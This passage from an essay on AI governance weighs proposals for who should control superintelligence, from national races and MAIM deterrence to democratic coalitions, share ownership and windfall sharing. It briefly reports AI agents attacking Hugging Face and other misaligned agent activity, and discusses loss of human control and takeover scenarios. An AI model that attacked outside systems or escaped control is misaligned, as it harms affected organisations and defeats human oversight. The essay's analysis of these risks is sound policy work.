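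Amodei takes this danger more seriously. He ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second only to the Chinese Communist Party among the threats, ahead of AI companies. He would let democracies use AI for defence in any way that would not make them more like their autocratic enemies, which would rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He also worries that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, and suggests oversight from outside the executive branch. In June 2026 he proposed a ban on using fully autonomous weapons domestically, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). These are good limits, but the Pentagon refused to accept some similar ones from Anthropic, and a government with superintelligence would be harder to bargain with.

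Even a healthy American democracy would answer only to Americans, who are about 4% of the world's people, and nobody else could vote out the government that controlled their future. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, objects that Amodei divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while arming a military whose commander had just invaded another country. Democracies and autocracies still differ, but foreigners can reasonably want more protection than the winner's good intentions.

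### Would rivals let anyone win?

A country that expects to fall permanently behind has little time to prevent it. Aschenbrenner concedes that there will be strong incentives to strike a rival's data centres first. Bauschard makes the same point about China, which could see an overwhelming American lead as a reason to act before it is too late. Beijing might move against Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, or sabotage the American project.

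Aschenbrenner's deal is supposed to prevent this, but it would be made when America is about to become strong enough to break any promise. China would have to trust future American governments to leave it alone, yet Aschenbrenner himself argues that a treaty can't be expected to hold when one side could win everything by cheating.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of sabotage already deters the great powers from bidding for dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, a state that detected a rival's bid would try to sabotage it, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, then openly attacking power supplies, and finally bombing data centres. The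 paper rejects a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because rivals would see it and try to stop it before it succeeded.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on detection. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can retaliate afterwards, but MAIM requires a state to act beforehand on ambiguous evidence. Satellite photographs of a data centre can't show what the chips are doing, and the decisive step might be a better algorithm running on old hardware. In an intelligence explosion, a spy's report could be badly out of date by the time it arrived. Even OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents' attack on Hugging Face, and a foreign intelligence service would know far less. A state might bomb a harmless project for fear of acting too late, or wait for proof and find that its rival had already copied the model elsewhere.

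Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest reducing these risks by giving clear warnings about which acts would lead to which responses, building data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections. Inspections are the most promising because, without them, better security would make MAIM less stable. Aschenbrenner and Parrack have good reasons for wanting to keep Chinese spies out of American laboratories, but Beijing might also learn from those spies that nothing decisive was under way. MAIM is a good argument against an open bid for dominance, but a much less reliable way to keep the peace if somebody makes a secret bid.

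### China's position

China's government says it opposes the kind of monopoly that Aschenbrenner recommends. Its Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) states that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and opposes exclusive blocs and technological monopolies. Its 2021 position paper on military AI asks states not to seek absolute military advantage or use AI to pursue hegemony. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation.

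Some of China's conduct is consistent with this. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies publish open-weight models, and the government's 2025 "AI Plus" plan focuses on getting industry and public services to use AI rather than on racing to AGI. But the government's 2017 plan aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and China's army is developing AI weapons. China has also used AI surveillance to repress the Uyghurs, as Amodei points out. Shultz, who thinks Amodei is agitating for a cold war, accepts that China uses AI to tighten censorship and policing.

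In the official documents, Beijing objects to one country dominating others but doesn't call for checks on the Communist Party's power over people in China. A country that is behind also has an obvious interest in opposing monopolies, so the documents are poor evidence of what Beijing would do if it were ahead.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) adds that Xi Jinping said AI must develop under human control. These steps fall far short of arms control, but they give negotiators something to build on. Aschenbrenner's prediction that safety treaties are fanciful would be easier to accept if both governments had tried to negotiate one and failed.

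### A race with no winner

The case for racing assumes that whoever builds superintelligence will control it. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark argues that the entente strategy is against America's security interests, because nobody knows how to control such a system and whoever built it first would lose along with everyone else. Bauschard argues that Amodei's essay contradicts itself by warning that AI may escape human control while treating China's AI as an obedient weapon.

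Recent events have strengthened this objection. Aschenbrenner expected alignment to be a solvable engineering problem, and Dubach thinks that of all Aschenbrenner's claims, this one has probably held up worst. Parrack reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. Amodei wrote in September that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

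If a dictatorship's victory and a loss of control would be equally bad, slowing down is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of losing control by more than it raises the chance of the dictatorship winning. With invented figures, for example, a delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of losing control from 20% to 12% and raised the chance of the dictatorship winning from 10% to 13%. Parrack's analysis suggests that a country with so much more computing power could slow down and raise the dictatorship's chance of winning only slightly.

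Aschenbrenner can reply that he wants America to have a lead so that it can use it to work on safety. That is a fair defence of his plan, but it doesn't defend people who borrow his argument and never intend to slow down. Amodei's limit has a related weakness. A lead of a few months gives alignment researchers only those months, whether or not that is enough. To get more time without falling behind, America would need China's agreement.

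### Stopping everyone else

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew a more drastic conclusion from the same danger. He argued that one careful project would not save the world if a careless one could destroy it six months later, so the careful project would need to perform a "pivotal act", a single drastic step that stopped all others from building dangerous AI. His example was an AI that destroyed every graphics processor, the type of chip used to train most AI systems. He used it to show how much power the real act would need, not as a proposal.

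Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, had published objections to such plans two months earlier. He argued that a company that intended to shut down everyone else by force would frighten rivals and governments, who might race harder or attack it first. Its employees, planning to impose their will on the world, would also find it hard to trust one another or cooperate with outsiders. Critch thought developers could instead use AI to demonstrate the danger, and governments could then regulate the hardware with far more legitimacy than a company invading its competitors' data centres.

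Yudkowsky doubted that governments would act in time. That doubt is reasonable, but a secret plan to disable the world's computers gives governments a strong reason to act against the planner. Disabling the computers once might not be enough, either. Researchers would keep finding ways to build powerful AI with fewer chips, so whoever had stopped them once would need to keep watching and stopping them, and an emergency measure could turn into permanent rule. By 2023 Yudkowsky was calling for an international ban on large training runs, enforced by military strikes if necessary. This would still be coercive, but governments would negotiate the rules openly and no single project would hold the power.

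### Can good aims replace consent?

Yudkowsky had earlier proposed, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a goal for superintelligence that would avoid serving its builders. The superintelligence would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act where these idealised wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. In his simplest example, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box B serves what he wants better than giving him the box he asked for.

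Yudkowsky's proposal to give superintelligence a goal that counted everyone was partly meant to remove a motive for fighting. If every project would use that same goal, it would matter much less who finished first. He later advised against trying this with the first powerful AI, because a mistake in such a complicated goal could be disastrous. The builders would first give AI a limited task, such as a pivotal act, so they would still have to hold power for some time and then give it up.

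They would also have to decide whose wishes counted, how to idealise them and how much agreement was enough, and different answers could lead to different futures. Even with perfect information, people might still disagree, since some disputes about religion or liberty may not rest on factual mistakes. Nobody could easily tell a faithful extrapolation of people's wishes from one that an executive had secretly changed.

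Even if the procedure correctly predicted what people would agree to, a superintelligence that used the prediction to override what they actually say would leave them no way to correct it. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient on the assumption that the patient would agree, but they have to ask a patient who is awake, and humanity can be asked. Defenders of the procedure could reply that eight billion people will never agree unanimously and that democracies often overrule minorities. But voters can remove a government that they think has misjudged their interests. Aschenbrenner's reason for preferring democracy, that nobody knows the right values, applies here too.

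A controller's good aims are a reason to prefer it to another, but they don't give it the right to rule. Outsiders could consent only if they could inspect the procedure and reject it before it took effect, and a project racing its rivals would have a strong incentive not to ask them.

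## Would spreading control among many be safer?

If dozens of companies and states each controlled their own powerful AI systems, it would be harder for one leader to dominate. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that most people could still gradually lose their influence, even if every system did the job its owner gave it.

### Losing influence with nobody in charge

Governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need people. Workers earn about 60% of American GDP and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so most businesses can't make money without hiring people and pleasing them. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need does more than elections to keep institutions serving people, and that it is easy to overlook because institutions have always needed people.

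Competition could remove the need for human workers and officials. If one company has managers check every decision its AI makes, a rival that skips the checks can work faster and undercut it. A government that insists on human officers and regulators may fall behind one that doesn't. Once people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them train for it, which makes replacing humans with AI even more attractive.

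Each loss of human influence makes the next one harder to resist. A company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying for laws that let it replace more of them. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it whatever happened to them. Even a remedy such as taxing AI and supporting everybody from the proceeds can backfire, because people come to depend on the government for their income while the government no longer needs their taxes.

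Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare this to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people. A government funded by oil gains little from building schools, and one funded by AI profits would gain even less.

Governments that live on resource income don't all treat their citizens alike. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person from 1995 to 2014, and in each country one autocrat had ruled since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. One explanation is that Oman's ruler faced a real threat of revolt and provided public services to prevent it. An autocrat with a robot army would have less reason to do that. Norway has done better than either, but it was a stable democracy with honest officials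 before it found oil. It also still taxes and employs its citizens, so it doesn't show how a state would behave if it didn't need them.

The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explains the problem as a loss of bargaining power. European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent riots and strikes, which threatened their safety and stopped production. If AI and robots did the work, a strike would not stop production. Carvalho thinks workers could lose their bargaining power however many companies sell AI. Competition may therefore not protect people, because many owners who don't need workers have no more reason to bargain with them than a single owner does.

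Carvalho presents this as an unlikely catastrophe worth preparing for, and there is little sign of it so far. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu doubts that liberal democracy could survive if 50% to 70% of people became jobless. But he sees little evidence of wide AI adoption beyond coding, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*.

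Workers could be better paid than ever while losing the power to bargain, so wages may not give much warning. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialised economies, technology that reduced workers' share of income would raise their wages. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages also rise at first, then collapse before AI has taken over every task.

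### Could people defend themselves?

People without jobs could still own shares and vote. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, points out that if AI earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI earns wages, voters can tax those wages. Owners and officials with aligned AI could also ask it whether their policies were about to make them lose power, and get an honest answer. According to the notes, if alignment is solved, everybody losing control is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

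That argument is persuasive about presidents and chief executives. A few dozen of them, all with good advice, ought to be able to agree not to compete themselves out of power. It is much less reassuring for people who own little, and according to the notes, power could drift to a small group of owners and officials without a coup. Having more controllers also makes it harder for them to agree to hold back, even though it makes a dictator less likely. The notes' most plausible story of everyone losing power involves about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs.

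*How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests that voters could still step in by banning AI from critical sectors, or by letting AI-run companies grow only if they had a good record. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that scenarios of gradual decline include only feedback that makes matters worse, as if people would not organise against it. Industrialisation partly supports his view, since it caused so much unrest that every advanced economy built a welfare state. But those protesters had leverage because they could stop the factories, and people replaced by AI might not.

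Pensioners can't strike, yet elected governments are careful with pensions because pensioners vote. The "thin veneer" view that Leicht describes in *AI & Jobs*, on which groups get rights because they have the power to take them, is therefore too bleak as a general rule. But pensioners' votes count because officials, judges and police officers respect election results, and AI could replace those people too.

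Elites could also use AI to change what voters want. *Polarization by Design* (2025) presents an economic model in which an elite that needs majority approval has a reason to divide the public, and cheaper persuasion lets it do so faster. When two elites compete in the model, the public could become more or less divided.

A personal AI adviser for every citizen would help people see through this, but companies and governments would have advisers too, and *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* predicts that theirs would be better. Someone who sues a large company today can sometimes outwit its lawyers, since both sides think with human brains. A cheap AI system might never outwit one with far more computing power. The post concludes that people would still need a state committed to protecting them. If so, the best time to put legal limits on automated police forces,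 armies and ministries is while the state still needs human staff, who can refuse to work for it.

### Open models and defensive technology

Publishing the weights of the strongest models is the most direct way to break up control. Once people have copies, the developer can't cut them off or secretly alter those copies. Carvalho considers a world in which powerful AI is cheap to build and run, which seemed more likely after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. In that world, every country could have its own system, and AI companies could no longer threaten to withhold theirs.

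But a developer can't recall a published model, and users can strip out its safeguards. A model that could help design a pathogen would help anyone who wanted one. Running a free model also costs money. Carvalho notes that advanced uses may need a great deal of computing power, which would still favour whoever owned the most chips. Power might also move to the companies whose platforms people use to reach AI, much as the biggest internet profits went to Google and Facebook rather than to the makers of network equipment.

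Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a partial answer to the danger of misuse in his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*. He called it "d/acc", where "d" stands for defensive and decentralised, among other things, and "acc" for acceleration. It means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves without a central authority, such as better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software that is hard to hack. People who can easily defend themselves have less need of a powerful protector. This would make open models safer if defences kept up with them, but they may not, because fitting air filters in every public building would take years and anyone can download a new model in an afternoon.

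In addition to defence, Buterin suggested in 2025 that, as a last resort, large-scale AI chips should need weekly signatures from several international bodies to keep running. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so the bodies could slow AI down everywhere without being able to favour anyone.

Dean Ball, who works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, also rejects the most radical kind of decentralisation. Ball (2026) argues in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that America's founders set strong institutions against one another so that none could dominate, rather than scattering power as widely as possible. By that standard, a world is out of balance if any malicious person could easily harm millions or if a few companies control the economy. Ball also warns that people could keep voting and still lose their power, because rights on paper are only what James Madison called "parchment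 barriers".

A balance of power is a better aim than maximum decentralisation, but Ball doesn't say which institutions should hold the strongest models or how each would restrain the others. Madison could assume that every branch of government would need people to carry out its orders, but Ball himself explains that he can't assume this. He also works for a company that would be one of the powers in the balance, although he writes in a personal capacity.

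### A coalition of democracies

Several democracies could run the project together so that they balance one another. In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought prefers this to a national project like Aschenbrenner's because the other members could oppose one that became authoritarian. The arrangement would be temporary, so that members could design a better one later with AI's help. Non-member countries would receive large benefits and credible assurances that the project would respect their sovereignty.

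Members would have fixed, weighted votes. If every country had one vote, about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much power per person as the United States. If every person had one vote, a country could take over by growing its population faster than the others, which artificial wombs or digital citizens might make easy.

Forethought gives three reasons for leaving most of the world out. It doubts that the United States would give up enough power to join a global democracy. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the likely member countries. Finally, it argues that most of the benefit comes from avoiding one-person rule. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number who share power by a hundred million,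 while including all eight billion people multiplies it by only another 80.

The last step, from a hundred million people to eight billion, is an eightyfold increase, or 1.9 orders of magnitude rather than one. Forethought gets one by starting that step from "hundreds of millions" instead. With a coalition of 800 million people, the first step would be 8.9 orders of magnitude and the second would be 1. The first step is much larger either way, so the error does little to weaken the argument.

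The choice of scale for measuring how widely control is spread matters more. If we count in factors of ten, going from one ruler to ten counts as much as going from 800 million people to everyone. Counting individual people reverses the result, because a coalition of 800 million would still leave out nine tenths of humanity.

Forethought uses its scale to measure moral diversity, and each additional person does add less of that. But the number of people is a poor measure of diversity, because a thousand people from every part of the world might hold more varied moral views than a hundred million citizens of similar countries. People also want a say so that they can protect themselves, and the number of voters inside the coalition doesn't protect a country outside it.

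Even members might have little say. One draft treaty for such a project would give the United States 52% of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes, which the United States could just reach with the other founding members' 15%. Half of the computing power would be on those founders' territory, and their ability to switch it off might restrain the United States more than their votes would.

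### Selling shares to the world

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes keeping development in one or more companies, under government rules, and encouraging people and governments everywhere to buy shares. Bostrom thinks established property law would be more dependable than a hastily invented institution. Foreign investors would also have less reason to sabotage a project they partly owned. He intends the proposal mainly for the period before full superintelligence, and claims only that it compares well with the realistic alternatives.

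Bostrom compares it with a national project by using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality in which 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything. When a fraction *p* of people own everything in equal parts, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. If Americans, who are 4.2% of humanity, shared a national project equally and nobody else had any part in it, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that world share ownership is slightly more equal, at 0.90 to 0.92. He adds that equal control among Americans is an optimistic assumption. Even as vice president, Harry Truman didn't know about the Manhattan Project until Franklin Roosevelt died.

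This comparison leaves out how much control the people at the top would have, which matters because wealthier shareholders have more votes. If Americans, who are about 4.2% of humanity, shared a project equally, the most powerful 1% of humanity would have about 24% of the control. But the richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth, and Bostrom thinks share ownership is even more concentrated. By that measure, a national project would spread control more widely than shareholder ownership would.

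Control also differs from money in a way that a Gini coefficient doesn't measure. Someone with 0.01% of a company's shares receives 0.01% of the dividends, but has no say in its decisions if another shareholder has a majority of the votes. People too poor to buy shares would get neither dividends nor a say, unless governments or charities bought some shares for them, as Bostrom suggests.

Companies can also separate votes from profits. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares have one vote each and founders' shares can have 1,000 votes each. If founders held 10 of 1,000 shares, they would have 10,000 votes against everyone else's 990, or 91% of the total. Anthropic's founders kept their majority of the votes in a similar way.

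Bostrom has a more promising idea for sharing control that doesn't depend on wealth. Several countries could each hold a cryptographic key, and the company's data centres would run only while enough of them kept sending approval. Two thirds of the countries together could stop the project, but no country could do so alone. Like Buterin's chips, this would give outsiders a usable veto if the host country couldn't remove the key requirement or build secret data centres without it.

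### Sharing the money

A controller could also share the gains from superintelligence while keeping all the control. Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI proposed in 2020, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits, for example profits above 1% of world output. Companies might agree because the promise costs them little unless they earn such profits. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), without such a policy a narrow group, such as the owners of AI laboratories and data centres, is likely to capture most of the gains.

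Even a tiny share might be plenty for everyone else, but they would depend on the giver's continued goodwill. Bostrom imagines someone who ends up with 1,000 galaxies and gives away 0.1% of them, which would be enough for every living person to have ten solar systems. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models a case where AI remains a tool and other people have lost their leverage. In that model, what they get depends on how much the AI's controllers care about them. A company with superintelligence could also break the Windfall Clause if no court was strong enough to enforce it.

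*Superintelligence Strategy*, which set out MAIM, discusses ways to give people leverage like workers' power to withhold their labour. For example, each citizen might own the right to use a small part of the country's computing power, and could rent it out or refuse to. By refusing, people could put pressure on a government or company they disliked, which a monthly payment would not let them do. This would work only if the people running the data centres couldn't ignore a refusal.
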